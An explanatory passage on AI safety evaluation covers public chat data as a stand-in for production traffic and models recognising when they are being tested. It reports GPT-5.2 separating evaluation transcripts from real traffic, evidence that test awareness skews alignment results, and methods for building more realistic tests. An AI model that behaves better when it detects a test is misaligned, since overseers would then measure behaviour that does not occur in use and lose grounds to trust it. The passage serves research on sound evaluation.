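Outside researchers have no access to production traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. Five recent OpenAI models answered about 100,000 of these conversations, and the paper compares the resulting predictions with real rates of misbehaviour. 95% of the predictions were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate, which is accurate enough to tell common failures from very rare ones, but not to verify a rate. Errors were about 37 times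 larger for the misbehaviour most closely tied to long tasks with tools, which old chats rarely contain.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model may respond differently if something in the prompt shows that it is being tested, and the test then measures behaviour that may not occur in use. An ordinary image classifier gives the same answer to an image whether it comes from a test set or a hospital ward.

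Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It answered yes for 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests and for 5.4% of those from real traffic. In effect, GPT-5.2 acted as a domain classifier, like those used to detect a shift between batches of images, and separated the two sources almost perfectly. In its reasoning, it often cited obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named `solution.py`.

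A model may identify a test when asked but not mention it unprompted. When asked, GPT-5.2 labelled every SWE-bench transcript as an evaluation, but it never mentioned a test of its alignment in its reasoning while solving the problems. It mentioned such a test in 26.8% of cases on tests for scheming, compared with 0.018% in real traffic.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write that this recognition has already influenced the results of alignment tests (*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, 2026). Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 for Anthropic and found no severe misbehaviour. But the model voiced awareness of being tested so often that Apollo did not consider the result strong evidence, according to a passage from the system card that Ivanov quotes in a forum post.

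An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves on 0.1% of the inputs it classifies as tests and on 2% of all others. If it classifies 99% of tests correctly, the rate of misbehaviour measured in testing is $0.99\times0.1\%+0.01\times2\%\approx0.12\%$. If it misclassifies 5% of real requests as tests, the rate in use is $0.05\times0.1\%+0.95\times2\%\approx1.9\%$, about 16 times higher.

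Building tests from real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ChatGPT conversations as evaluations, nearly the same share as for real ones. Tasks with tools are harder to imitate because the simulation must supply realistic files and replies from other software. Williams and colleagues used another language model to invent these replies, then asked GPT-5.4 to pick the real transcript from each pair. At first, it picked the simulated one in only 11.6% of pairs. After the researchers gave the simulator the original transcript, the matching code and examples of past replies, among other things, that share rose to 49.5%, close to chance. A more capable model might still notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed, so developers would need to repeat the check for each new model.
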